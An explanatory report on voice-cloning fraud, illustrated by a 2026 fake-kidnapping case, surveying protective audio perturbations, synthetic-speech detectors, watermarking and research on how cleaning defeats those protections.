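# Protecting voices from cloning: perturbing recordings, detecting synthetic speech and watermarking generated audio

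## How cloned-voice fraud works and where a defence can intervene

Voice cloning generates speech that sounds like a particular person, either from typed text or by converting another speaker's voice. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, says the technology has medical uses for people who have lost their voices through accident or illness. The agency also warns that criminals use cloned voices to extort money from families and small businesses, and that voice artists can lose their livelihoods to copies of their voices.

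Engineers have developed three main technical protections. Before publishing a recording, a speaker can add a protective perturbation, a small computed change meant to spoil cloning while sounding the same to people. A deepfake detector is a classifier that scores whether speech is human or synthetic from the sound alone, without relying on a deliberate mark. The company behind a speech generator can add a watermark, an inaudible signal that a separate program, the watermark reader, can later recognise.

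### One call, from clip to payment

On 14 May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man asked whether her daughter had panic attacks, then put on a crying woman who said she was sorry. Del Mastro (2026) wrote "IT WAS HER VOICE" in *The Worst Day of My Life*, her testimony to the US Senate. The man said the daughter had seen a drug deal, his boss had ordered him to take her, and he wanted $20,000. Del Mastro followed his instructions for about five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places, as Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*. The caller had promised to release the daughter at a grocery store. When Del Mastro could not find her there, she rang her daughter, who had been at work the whole time.

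Most retellings overstate how certain it is that software produced the voice. The headline of Good Morning America's *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice* (2026) calls the AI "suspected". ConsumerAffairs' *That panicked call from a loved one could be AI* (2026), published after the Senate hearing, calls the voice an AI-generated imitation without explaining how anyone established that. The Martinez police were still investigating in October.

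If the caller did clone the voice, he started with a reference recording, the sample of the target's speech that a cloning system imitates. The FTC's *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* warns that a short clip is enough, perhaps one from content posted online. Arshad cites a test by McAfee, a security company, in which three seconds of speech yielded a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. McAfee sells protection against scams, so it has a commercial interest in saying that very little speech is needed, and a percentage match does not show whether a mother would mistake the clone for her daughter. Still, nobody disputes that the clip can be short, and most people with a social media account have published a longer one.

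The cloning system next has to separate how the voice sounds from the words spoken. Many systems do this with a speaker embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the voice whatever the words. Developers train a neural network on recordings of thousands of people until clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows. This is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) would have a similarity of 0.

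Speaker verification software, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, commonly relies on this comparison. A bank that identifies customers by voice stores an embedding of each customer, computes a new one when somebody calls, and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Cloning software works from much the same description of a voice as the bank's software does, and a clone whose embedding is close enough to the customer's is also accepted.

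Once the voice is captured, the system generates new speech by text-to-speech or voice conversion. In text-to-speech, the criminal types a sentence and the model produces it in the target's voice, working out the pronunciation, rhythm and pitch. In voice conversion, somebody speaks the sentence aloud, and the software keeps the words and timing but replaces the speaker's voice with the target's. Conversion suits a staged kidnapping because an accomplice can sob while speaking. It can also run live if the software is fast enough, but the Martinez caller used the voice only briefly and did the rest of the talking himself, so a clip prepared in advance would have been enough.

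Older methods adjusted the model to each target speaker, which took more recordings and more work. Zero-shot cloning skips that step because the model has already learned from many speakers how a description of a voice relates to its sound. The user supplies a short reference recording of a new speaker and gets speech in that voice immediately. Some recent systems use a neural codec instead of a single embedding. The codec is a learned compressor that turns the reference recording into compact codes and can rebuild sound from them. The model then continues the sequence of codes in the same voice, much as a language model continues a text.

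None of this requires skill from the user. Arshad describes a March 2025 assessment of six popular cloning products by the US non-profit Consumer Reports. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) let testers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio and had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. The user only had to tick a box claiming the legal right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI had made it harder to clone a voice without consent.

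The criminal then sends the finished speech over a phone line, which makes it harder to recognise as synthetic. A conventional telephone channel carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz and compresses what remains. This removes much of the fine detail that might reveal a synthetic voice, and listeners already expect phone calls to sound poor.

Finally, someone acts on what they heard. In Martinez, it was a mother at her breakfast table. In companies, it is often an employee with authority to pay. Arshad describes a finance worker in Hong Kong who paid out about $25.6 million of the British engineering firm Arup's money in 2024, after a video call on which every colleague was a deepfake. A bank may also act, by accepting a cloned voice as a customer's or by releasing the money that a frightened customer asks for.

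### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 1,008,597 complaints of online crime to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with losses of $20.877 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were "AI Related", with losses of $893.3 million (4.3%). People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints and bore 39% of those losses.

Very little of the $893 million clearly involves a cloned voice. Investment scams account for $632 million, but the AI in those may be a chatbot that writes the messages or a faked video of a celebrity. Two of the FBI's other categories are closer to cloned-voice fraud. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, accounted for 135 AI-related complaints and $30.3 million in losses, but this includes emails written by chatbots. For "distress" scams, in which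 a caller imitates a relative in trouble, the FBI gives losses of just over $5 million. A single loss the size of Arup's would nearly double the business email compromise figure and far exceed the one for distress scams.

Even the $5 million is hard to interpret. IC3 files each complaint under a single type of crime, and a kidnapping call like the one to Del Mastro fits its definition of extortion at least as well as that of a confidence scam. The breakdown by type is also incomplete, because the listed types add up to about 13,500 of the 22,364 complaints.

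The larger problem is that a complaint is labelled AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, and the person writing it is usually the victim. Victims who never suspected a clone don't mention one, so the count can be too low. It can also be too high, because someone who has read about cloning in the news may blame it when the caller was an accomplice crying into the phone. Family emergency scams worked this way for years before cloning software existed, with a crying stranger frightening parents. Few people record their calls, so there is seldom any audio to correct the count.

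The FBI believes that the error is mostly an undercount. Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, while those with a reported AI link came to $632 million, and the FBI takes this gap to show that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it, because the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI.

Surveys can count victims who never reported a scam. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026. Six percent said they had personally lost money to a scammer in 2025, from which Gallup estimates 15 million victims and about $68 billion in losses. A few very large losses account for much of that total, and its 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Only 13% of the scams had been reported to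 the FTC or federal law enforcement.

Respondents said that 12% of the scams in the survey included "AI or a deepfake". Gallup left that judgement to them and warns that they may find it hard to make. The percentage is based on 472 people from affected households, so it represents about 57 answers, and the question covered faked images and video as well as voices. Nobody knows whether the scams with AI in them cost more or less than the others, so the survey does not support multiplying 12% by $68 billion to get $8 billion of AI fraud.

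The Consumer Federation of America's *Testimony of Ben Winters Before U.S. Senate Committee on Aging Hearing* (2026) puts the true cost of online scams at 7 to 25 times the $21 billion that Americans reported. Even the low end, $147 billion, is above the top of Gallup's interval, although Gallup asked only about individuals' losses from each household's costliest scam.

Neither the FBI nor Gallup counts cloned voices separately. Their figures show that fraud is very large and that victims report only a small part of it. It is unknown how much of this fraud depends on cloning, and therefore how much money even a perfect defence against cloning would save. According to ConsumerAffairs, Paul Benda of the American Bankers Association told the senators that generative AI is "industrializing" traditional scams. This is probably the right way to think about cloning, which improves scams that can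 also work without it.

### Where each protection would have had to act

The Martinez call gives each of the technical protections a place and a deadline.

| Stage | In the Martinez case | What can act |
|---|---|---|
| Speech becomes public | Source unknown; typically a video on social media | Protective perturbation, added before posting |
| Software generates the clone | Tool unknown, if there was one | Watermark, added by the generator |
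| The call | A brief crying voice, then hours of instructions | Deepfake detector or watermark reader on the phone or in the network |
| The payment | Wire transfers from several places | Questions from a clerk; a call to the daughter |
| The investigation | Police inquiry | Deepfake detector or watermark reader, if a recording exists |

A perturbation would have had to be in the daughter's recordings before the caller collected them, perhaps years earlier. A watermark needs one party willing to add it and another willing to look for it. A detector needs no preparation by the daughter or the maker of the cloning tool, but on this call it would have had only a short burst of crying to analyse. It would also have had to warn Del Mastro before she drove off to send the money. The fraud ended when she made an ordinary call to her daughter. ConsumerAffairs recommends making such a call and agreeing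 on a code word within the family.

### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

US regulators have looked at the problem along the same timeline. In November 2023 the FTC opened a public competition for ideas to protect consumers from cloned voices, and in April 2024 it announced the winners. Under the FTC's official rules, an entry had to address at least one of three intervention points:

- prevention or authentication, meaning methods that limit the use of cloning software by unauthorised users;
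- real-time detection or monitoring, meaning methods that detect cloned voices or the use of cloning technology;
- post-use evaluation, meaning methods that check afterwards whether a clip contains a cloned voice.

These points are moments in time and do not correspond one to one with the technical protections. A deepfake detector, for example, can analyse a call as it happens or a voicemail the next day.

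Entries could earn up to 50 of 100 points for how well the idea worked and how feasible it was to deploy, including how many consumers it could reach and whether phone companies would have to change their networks. They could earn up to 30 for resilience, which covered how the idea would keep up with better cloning and how easily criminals could counter it. The remaining 20 were for placing responsibility on companies and sparing consumers the work. An entry that scored zero on any of the three could not win. An internal panel chose up to 20 finalists from one-page abstracts and optional videos, and three outside judges then read explanations of at most ten pages. Entrants supplied whatever test results they had and could submit ideas that were still conceptual, so a prize marks a promising design but does not measure its performance.

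Three entries shared $35,000. AI Detect, from the small company OmniSpeech, distinguishes genuine from synthetic voice patterns. DeFake, by Ning Zhang of Washington University in St. Louis, adds perturbations to voice samples to hinder cloning. OriginStory, by Visar Berisha and colleagues, authenticates human speech at the moment of recording. Sensors already built into many devices measure the sound together with signals from the speaker's throat and mouth, and the device embeds the result in the audio as a watermark or signature. A fourth winner, from the category for larger organisations, received recognition but no money.

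OriginStory marks human speech at the recording device, whereas a watermark usually marks the output of a speech generator. A missing mark is therefore the warning, and a criminal has to forge a mark rather than remove one. The drawback is that every honest caller without the right device looks suspicious. The FTC concluded overall that there is "still no silver bullet". No money went to a scheme for marking generated speech, and the agency's article on the results pointed out that fraudsters may be able to remove such marks or distort the audio until it seems authentic.

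### Two ways to be wrong

To compare detectors one needs error rates, and there are two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of genuine human recordings that a detector wrongly flags as synthetic. The miss rate is the share of fakes that it accepts as human. (Usage varies. The FTC's article calls it a false positive when a bank accepts a cloned voice as authentic, which is the opposite error.)

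Suppose a detector scores each recording from 0 to 1, with higher scores for speech that seems more synthetic, and a tester tries it on ten human recordings and ten clones.

- Human: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.65, 0.80
- Cloned: 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.88, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98

If the detector flags everything above 0.55, it wrongly flags two of the ten humans and misses two of the ten clones. The error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, here 20%, is called the equal error rate (EER). A detector that guesses at random has an EER of 50%. Raising the threshold to 0.82 eliminates false positives, but the detector then misses five clones. Lowering it to 0.42 leaves one missed clone and three wrongly flagged humans. Researchers quote the EER because it summarises this trade-off in one number. They also use it for speaker verification, with impostors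 in place of fakes.

The equal error rate (EER) makes a detector look more useful for screening ordinary phone calls than it is, because nearly all of those calls are genuine. If 10 out of 100,000 calls use a cloned voice, a detector operating at an EER of 5% catches nine or ten of them but also flags about 5,000 genuine callers, so roughly one alarm in 500 is correct.

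## How a protective perturbation is made

Engineers add a protective perturbation to a recording so that software cloning from it will produce a stranger's voice or unusable speech. Random hiss at a bearable volume does not do this reliably, so they compute the perturbation using a cloning model.

### The optimisation problem

A digital recording is a list of numbers, called samples, that trace the sound wave. At 16,000 samples per second, five seconds of speech is a list of 80,000 numbers, each between −1 and 1. Call this list x. The perturbation d is a second list of the same length, and the speaker publishes the sum x + d. Let E be the speaker encoder, the part of a cloning system that turns a recording into a speaker embedding. In its simplest form the problem is to

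minimise cos(E(x + d), E(x)), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i.

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, dᵢ is the change to sample i, and ε is the budget, the largest change allowed to any sample. In a common variant, the defender chooses another speaker, whose embedding is t, and maximises cos(E(x + d), t) under the same limit. The cloner then bases its speech on that speaker's voice.

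Because the encoder is a neural network, software can find d by computing gradients instead of trying out values for 80,000 numbers, which would take far too long. The gradient measures, for each sample, how fast the similarity would change if that sample rose slightly. In each step, the software adds the current d to x, runs the sum through the encoder and compares the result with E(x). It then works backwards through the network to get the gradient, moves every sample of d a small fixed distance in the direction that lowers the similarity, and trims any sample that has passed ε back to that limit. It repeats this with the new d. The starting d is usually faint random noise, because at d = 0 the two embeddings are identical and the gradient is zero.

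*VoiceCloak* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets ε to 0.002 and takes 50 steps of 0.00004, so a sample that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the limit on the last one. A change of 0.002 is 54 decibels below the loudest sound the file can hold. Such a small change can matter because tens of thousands of these changes all push the embedding in the same direction, whereas random ones mostly cancel out. In the paper's tests, speaker verification accepted 76.5% of the clones made from untouched recordings. Random noise reduced this to 55.2%, and a computed perturbation of about the same loudness reduced it to 11.4%.

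### Misdirecting a zero-shot cloner

A zero-shot cloner has fixed parameters and gets the target's voice only from the reference recording, so a perturbation that shifts the recording's speaker embedding also changes the cloned voice. *De-AntiFake* (2025) traces this kind of defence to Attack-VC, the method in *Defending Your Voice* (2020). Attack-VC's "embedding attack" runs only the speaker encoder, so it takes little computation. Its "feedback attack" generates speech from the perturbed recording and measures the embedding of that output, which is closer to what a victim would hear but requires running the whole cloner at every optimization step.

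VoiceGuard (2023) applied the perturbation directly to the waveform and used a model of human hearing. AntiFake (2023) optimised the perturbation against several encoders at once. *SafeSpeech* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AntiFake steers the embedding towards the speaker with the least similar voice, while Attack-VC steers it towards a random speaker of the opposite gender.

Moving the embedding towards a target voice works better than only moving it away from the original speaker. When Hu and colleagues used only the embedding part of their objective, speaker verification accepted 8.6% of clones. This rose to 19.9% when they removed the pull towards an average voice of the opposite gender. Xu (2026), in *Silence-the-Mimic*, found that a target mainly improved the sound. For one cloner, FreeVC, pushing the embedding away from the original speaker instead of towards a chosen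 one lowered the predicted quality of the protected recordings from 3.80 to 3.38 on a five-point scale, with almost no change in protection. Xu's explanation is that real speech can produce a real person's embedding, so the software does not have to distort the recording as much to reach it.

Xu tested the protection on 500 utterances by 100 speakers in VCTK, a standard collection of read English. The verification model ECAPA-TDNN accepted 0.4% of clones made with QuickVC, 1.2% with FreeVC, 4.6% with GPT-SoVITS and 34.4% with TriAAN-VC. These results are close to best-case because Xu computed each perturbation with the same encoder that the cloner used. They also depend on the verifier, since another model, Pyannote, accepted 31.2% of the same GPT-SoVITS clones.

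### Spoiling recordings as training material

A criminal with minutes of the target's speech instead of seconds can fine-tune a cloning model by continuing its training on those recordings. Misdirecting the embedding is then much less effective, because training adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the recordings, which still sound like the target. Many such models do not use a reference recording to generate speech. The user enters a speaker number and a text, and the parameters encode the voice.

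The defender therefore has to make the recordings useless for training. A model learns from its errors, so a perturbation that makes those errors small from the start leaves it little to learn. Researchers first built such "unlearnable examples" to protect data from classifiers. One method for speech is Pivotal Objective Perturbation (POP). *Enkidu* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) describes POP as minimising the reconstruction error, the gap between a recording and the model's version of it.

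SafeSpeech uses the same idea as its core. Let G(x + d) be the speech that a model generates from the altered recording and its transcript. Let M be the mel spectrogram, a chart of energy over time in frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. The objective is to

minimise ‖M(x + d) − M(G(x + d))‖₁,

where the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two charts. Compared with zero-shot protection, the goal is reversed: the perturbation reduces an error instead of creating one.

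Zhang and colleagues chose this error from the eight that BERT-VITS2, their text-to-speech model, uses to train its generator. One of the others concerns the duration of sounds and depends only on the text, so changing the audio cannot affect it. Some exist only in certain models. Nearly every speech generator, however, has to match its output to the recording, which is what the chosen error measures. In a trial on ten recordings, a perturbation cut this error from 98.8 to 16.7, while the other terms hardly changed. Leaving out the other terms also cut the computing time for one sample from 10.3 to 4.0 seconds.

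Models trained on recordings altered in this way still produced faint but recognisable pronunciation. SafeSpeech's full objective, Speech PErturbative Concealment (SPEC), therefore also minimises the distance between the generated speech and random noise, with a weight of ten. A model trained on the resulting recordings learns to associate the speaker with noise.

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on one speaker from LibriTTS, a collection of audiobook readings. They measured the similarity between the embeddings of cloned and real speech, counting anything above 0.25 as a successful clone. They also measured the word error rate, which is the number of mistakes speech recognition software makes as a percentage of the words spoken. With BERT-VITS2, SPEC lowered the similarity from 0.604 to 0.204 and raised the word error rate from 24% to 99.6%. Eighty people recruited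 online rated the resulting speech 1.07 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for speech from a model trained on clean recordings.

The method did less well on a second collection, CMU ARCTIC, which has many speakers and shorter sentences. The average similarity stayed slightly above the threshold for BERT-VITS2 (0.273) and StyleTTS 2 (0.267), and the recognition software got only 17% of StyleTTS 2's words wrong. By the paper's criterion, the average clone from those two models still succeeded.

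*SpeechShield* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, DSN 2026) aims at the same kind of attacker. It optimises the perturbation to disrupt the harmonics, the regularly spaced overtones that give a voice much of its character. It also spreads energy into the gaps between them, which is meant to make the perturbation hard for noise-removal software to separate from the voice. Across five models fine-tuned on LibriTTS, the average similarity was 0.09 and the word error rate 97%.

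SpeechShield also gives the clearest evidence that the two kinds of attack need different objectives. Against Seed-VC, a zero-shot voice converter, its standard perturbation left the similarity at 0.79. When Liu and colleagues added a term that pushes the speaker embedding away from the original, the similarity fell to 0.19. They averaged only ten trials, but the difference is large.

Perturbations designed to disrupt training can also give some protection against zero-shot cloning. SafeSpeech, by Zhang and colleagues, lowered the similarity of zero-shot clones by F5-TTS from 0.885 to 0.094, although FishSpeech still reached 0.301. The evidence conflicts on whether AntiFake, which was designed against zero-shot cloning, also protects against fine-tuning. In the SafeSpeech test, BERT-VITS2 reached a similarity of 0.254 after fine-tuning on recordings protected with AntiFake. Liu and colleagues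 report almost the same figure in their main comparison but about 0.52 in a preliminary trial with a single speaker, which would be a clear failure of AntiFake.

### Working without the attacker's model

To compute a gradient, the defender needs access to the cloning model's inner workings, which researchers call a white-box setting. This is unrealistic because people who post videos don't know which software a criminal will use. The defender instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a publicly available model that stands in for the unknown one. This can work because models trained for the same task on similar speech rely on similar features of a voice.

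A perturbation may still exploit a quirk of its surrogate that no other model shares. The defender can reduce this risk by using an ensemble of K surrogate encoders, E₁ to E_K, and minimising the average of cos(Eₖ(x + d), Eₖ(x)). A change that misdirects only one encoder then lowers the average little. An ensemble takes roughly K times the computing. Zhang and colleagues used BERT-VITS2 alone as the surrogate in their main tests, and suggest an ensemble as a future improvement at "a significant computational cost".

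Xu tested how well ensembles transfer by computing perturbations on three older open models and then cloning the voices with ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose model is secret. Verification accepted 28.5% of clones from recordings protected by Silence-the-Mimic and 18.2% from those protected by AntiFake. But AntiFake also degraded the recordings more, with a predicted quality of 2.30 out of 5, against 3.37 for Silence-the-Mimic. Silence-the-Mimic had worked much better against three of the four cloners whose encoders were known, where Xu measured acceptance rates of 0.4% to 4.6%.

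### Why diffusion-based cloners needed a new design

A diffusion model generates speech by starting from random noise and removing it gradually, often in dozens of steps, with the reference recording guiding each one. Hu and colleagues give two reasons why this defeats older perturbations. The gradient has to pass back through every step and can fade to almost nothing. The reference also enters the process at many points, so disrupting any one encoder may not spoil the clone.

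VoiceCloak takes its gradients from a few early steps, which fix the broad structure of the sound, and combines four objectives.

- It moves the recording's representation away from the speaker and towards the opposite gender, using WavLM, a general speech model, in place of any particular cloner's encoder.
- It disrupts attention, the mechanism that matches the characteristics of the reference voice to the sounds to be spoken.
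- It inflates the model's estimate of how to get from noise to speech, which throws the denoising off course.
- It pushes the model's internal features towards those that pure noise would produce.

When 479 LibriTTS utterances were protected with VoiceCloak and cloned with DiffVC, verification accepted 11.4% of the clones, and their predicted quality fell from 3.96 to 2.36 out of 5. Hu and colleagues count a defence as successful only if the clone both fails verification and scores below 3 for quality. By this measure, VoiceCloak succeeded 71.4% of the time on LibriTTS and 63.4% on VCTK. They report an average of 66.7% across three diffusion models, but this includes DiffVC, which they optimised against. The average for the two models they did not optimise against is 64.4%.

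The claim that older defences are "largely ineffective" against diffusion overstates these results. VoiceGuard reduced the share of clones accepted on LibriTTS to 16.5%, though with a much louder perturbation. VoicePrivacy, a 2024 method about as quiet as VoiceCloak, reduced it to 20.8%. VoiceCloak's embedding objective alone, with 8.6% of clones accepted, hid the speaker's identity slightly better than all four of its objectives together. The older methods failed to ruin the cloned speech, and this difference accounts for most of VoiceCloak's lead in the combined measure. A scammer impersonating a relative needs a voice that the victim recognises, so clear speech in a stranger's voice would already be a good outcome. Zhang and colleagues argue, however, that criminals can still use such speech, for example to conceal who is calling.

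### Keeping the change quiet, or making it plausible

Limiting the change to each sample only roughly controls what people hear. A listener can easily hear a faint tone in a silent pause but may miss a much stronger one during a loud vowel, because a sound masks quieter sounds that are close to it in pitch and time. A psychoacoustic model estimates the masking threshold, the level below which an added sound should be inaudible, for each short moment and narrow band of frequencies.

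Silence-the-Mimic builds this threshold into the constraint. It converts the recording into a spectrogram and optimises the change there. After every step it trims the result so that parts of the sound below the threshold stay below it and audible parts change only within a fixed tolerance. A tolerance of zero would leave the audible parts unchanged. Xu's experiments used a higher tolerance that altered them slightly, so the protection figures are not for a fully masked perturbation. Xu measured sound quality with software rather than listening tests.

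AntiFake and SafeSpeech instead add to the objective a penalty for audible damage. The result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. When Xu ran AntiFake against FreeVC and varied the weight tenfold, one extreme gave recordings a predicted quality of 3.80 but let 96.7% of clones pass verification. At the other extreme, only 5% passed, but predicted quality fell to 1.57, and few people would want to publish recordings that poor.

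Perturbations meant to be imperceptible are therefore mostly audible. SafeSpeech's listeners rated the naturalness of protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5, although 98.3% of them recognised the same speaker. SpeechShield's perturbation is far more intrusive. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the signal-to-noise ratio was about −2.5 decibels, so the perturbation carried almost 80% more energy than the speech itself. An automatic rating put the naturalness of the protected speech at 2.12 out of 5. The paper calls this perceptually friendly, but the speech would probably sound too unnatural for a podcast.

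Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, give up on inaudibility altogether. Their software identifies the setting of a recording, such as a park or an airport, and mixes in real background noise from a similar place:

protected recording = x(t) + γ · m(t) · n(t).

Here n(t) is the noise at time t, γ is its overall strength, and m(t) is a mask between 0 and 1 that scales the noise at each moment. The noise clip is fixed, so the optimiser adjusts only γ and m(t) to lower the similarity between the speaker embeddings of the original and protected recordings, while keeping the energy of the noise between 1% and 10% of that of the speech.

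The recordings remained easy to understand, with a word error rate of 3.6%, but the similarity fell by only 5.5%. Sang and Liu stress a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, which shows that the fall is consistent across recordings, not that it is large enough to matter. A recording has a similarity of 1 with itself, so a 5.5% fall leaves about 0.945, far above the 0.25 at which SafeSpeech counts a voice as cloned. Sang and Liu also did not train a complete cloning model on the protected recordings; they used the change in the embedding as a stand-in. They argue that speech-enhancement software tends to preserve background noise that suits the scene, which is doubtful because ordinary noise suppression is meant to remove sounds like traffic and crowds.

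### How long it takes to protect a recording

Computing a new perturbation for every clip is slow because each step runs a neural network forwards and backwards. Papers report the computing time either in seconds per clip or as a multiple of the clip's length, where a value below 1 means the computation takes less time than playing the clip.

| Method | Work for each new recording | Reported time | Source of the figure |
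|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceCloak | 50 steps | 149 s | Hu and colleagues |
| VoiceGuard | 3,000 steps, then 1,500 to refine the sound | 31–156 s | Xu |
| AntiFake | 1,000 steps | 38–58 s | Xu |
| SceneGuard | 50 steps | 10–15 s | Sang and Liu |
| POP | Optimisation on a surrogate | 1.9 × length | Feng and colleagues |
| Silence-the-Mimic | 80 steps | 1–4 s | Xu |
| SpeechShield | 7–12 steps from a learned starting point | 0.40–0.56 × length | Liu and colleagues |
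| Enkidu | Attaching a finished patch | 0.004 × length | Feng and colleagues |

All the figures in seconds, and SpeechShield's, were measured on powerful graphics processors, which differed between methods. Papers can also report very different times for the same method. Feng and colleagues report that VoiceGuard takes 0.45 times the length of the audio, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's figure of 31 seconds or more for an utterance lasting a few seconds. For AntiFake, Feng and colleagues report 28 times the length of the audio, whereas Liu and colleagues measured 4 to 7 times, partly because Liu's team stopped as soon as the perturbation was strong enough. The table is therefore a guide to orders of magnitude, not a ranking of the methods.

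Silence-the-Mimic, from October 2026, still optimises every clip separately. Its headline speedup of 45.3 times comes from a comparison with VoiceGuard on a single cloner, QuickVC. When Xu limited AntiFake to the same 80 steps, Silence-the-Mimic was only 1.6 times faster. Most of the gain therefore comes from needing fewer steps. Its limit on audible change is built in, so it does not need hundreds of steps to repair the sound.

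Reusable perturbations are computed in advance. Enkidu learns one pattern of frequency changes per speaker from a few samples, then applies it to recordings of any length. Applying the pattern takes 0.004 times the recording's length, or about a quarter of a second for a minute of speech, but this excludes the time needed to train each user's pattern first. *RVCBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests voice cloning against such defences, trained the pattern for ten rounds in its own run of Enkidu.

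SafeSpeech can also reuse a perturbation computed from a single clip by cutting or repeating it to fit the speaker's other recordings. When Zhang and colleagues tested this, it held the similarity after fine-tuning to 0.197. In a live demonstration, they recorded about five seconds of a volunteer's speech, took 10.6 seconds to compute a perturbation and then played it continuously through a loudspeaker in the room. Including the other processing, protection began after about 14 seconds.

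SpeechShield is a compromise between reusing a perturbation and optimising a new one for each clip. It uses samples of a user's speech to learn a "meta-perturbation", a starting point that already suits the voice, and then adapts it to each new clip in a few steps. It also works on a compressed representation of the audio, which has far fewer numbers to adjust than the waveform. For clips averaging 3.4 seconds, SpeechShield took 1.9 seconds to reach the target level of protection, and about ten times as long without the learned starting point. These times exclude preparing the starting point, which takes 180 steps for each training sample.

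Even software that processes speech faster than playback adds a delay, because it has to wait for the end of a segment before it can start. With segments of 0.9 seconds, Liu and colleagues' method needed 0.65 seconds for a weaker level of protection, so listeners would hear the first word at least a second and a half late. That delay is tolerable in a livestream but would make a phone conversation awkward.

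## How well perturbation works against real cloning systems

A speaker who publishes a perturbed recording does not know which software an attacker will use to clone it, or whether the attacker will process it first. Tests show that protection weakens considerably against software the defender did not plan for. Published results seem to conflict on whether an attacker can clean a protected recording and then clone it, partly because the studies define success differently.

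### Cloners the defence was not built for

*De-AntiFake*, a paper from the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference, tested the protections AntiFake, Attack-VC and VoiceGuard on five sentences from each of 25 audiobook readers. The researchers cloned the voices from the protected recordings with six zero-shot systems and checked the clones with two speaker verification models. Because cloning sometimes fails even from a clean recording, they kept only the 739 of 750 cases in which a clone of the unprotected recording passed at least one verifier.

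Across six cloners, one verifier accepted an average of 15% of clones made from AntiFake-protected speech, and the other accepted 16%. AntiFake computes its perturbation against four speaker encoders. For the four cloners that relied on those encoders, between 0% and 6% of clones passed, compared with between 33% and 46% for the other two, OpenVoice and Seed-VC. The higher range better indicates what speakers can expect.

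The results for the other two defences, Attack-VC and VoiceGuard, are closer to a best case, because the researchers gave the defender full access to each cloner and adjusted the perturbation until fewer than 20% of clones passed. On average, 11% of clones passed with Attack-VC and 4% with VoiceGuard. These averages leave out Seed-VC, where the researchers could not get either defence to work because Seed-VC takes information about the voice from the sound spectrum as well as from a speaker embedding.

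### What cleaning recovers

An attacker may also try purification, which is processing meant to remove a protective perturbation before cloning. The attacker does not need to know which defence the speaker used, and has enough reason to try purification if the recording has faint artefacts or a first clone sounds wrong.

In *De-AntiFake*, simple processing such as filtering or compression did little to remove the protection. Even with the best of these methods, the verifiers accepted between about 10% and 19% of clones made from recordings protected by AntiFake, roughly the same as without processing. Generative cleaning, in which a diffusion model rebuilds the speech, worked much better. The table gives the average share of clones accepted, with a range where the two verifiers differed.

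| Defence | No cleaning | Best earlier diffusion-based cleaner | *De-AntiFake*'s own cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| Attack-VC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

AntiFake resisted the earlier cleaner better than the other defences did, but lost most of that advantage against the new one. After the new cleaning, it also hardly mattered whether the defender had known the cloning system. On the two systems the defender had not known, 63% to 81% of clones passed, compared with 63% to 82% on the four it had known.

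A clone that fools verification software may not fool a relative, so the researchers also ran a listening test. Twenty people each heard 40 pairs of clips, one of the real speaker and one of a clone, and judged whether both came from the same person and how sure they were. To listeners, clones made from cleaned recordings sounded more like the real speaker than clones made from protected ones, and the new cleaner increased the resemblance more than earlier cleaners did. Each pair used a randomly chosen defence and cloner, so the test is too small to rank the defences.

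In *VocalBridge*, Abbasihafshejani, Sakib and Jadliwala (2026) ran a much larger test, with 4,526 protected recordings and about 290,000 clones for each cleaner. They tested five defences: AntiFake, Attack-VC, POP, SafeSpeech and GAN-ADV, a 2024 method in which a trained network generates the perturbation. They cloned the voices with six synthesis tools and checked the results with three verifiers.

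Their main measure is the recovery rate, which is the share of initially rejected clones that verification accepted after cleaning. With the better version of their diffusion-based cleaner, the recovery rate averaged 45% for Attack-VC, 36% for POP, 33% for GAN-ADV, 32% for AntiFake and 29% for SafeSpeech. They also tested the cleaner from *De-AntiFake*, which did better than theirs only on AntiFake, at 39%.

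The individual results behind these averages range from 4% to 76%, depending on the defence, the synthesis tool and the verifier. For AntiFake and the tool StyleTTS 2, recovery was 55% with one verifier and 7% with another for the same clones. A recovery figure for a defence therefore means little unless the verifier is named.

The attacker in this study trains the cleaner on protected speech from other people. To test whether that speech must be protected by the defence being attacked, Abbasihafshejani and colleagues trained a version on GAN-ADV recordings alone. Recovery stayed about the same for POP (29%, compared with 28% for the standard version) and Attack-VC (41%, compared with 42%), but dropped from 26% to 18% for AntiFake and from 28% to 22% for SafeSpeech. The paper describes the two versions as closely aligned across all defences, which overstates the match for AntiFake and SafeSpeech.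 Still, keeping a method secret gives a defender only limited protection.

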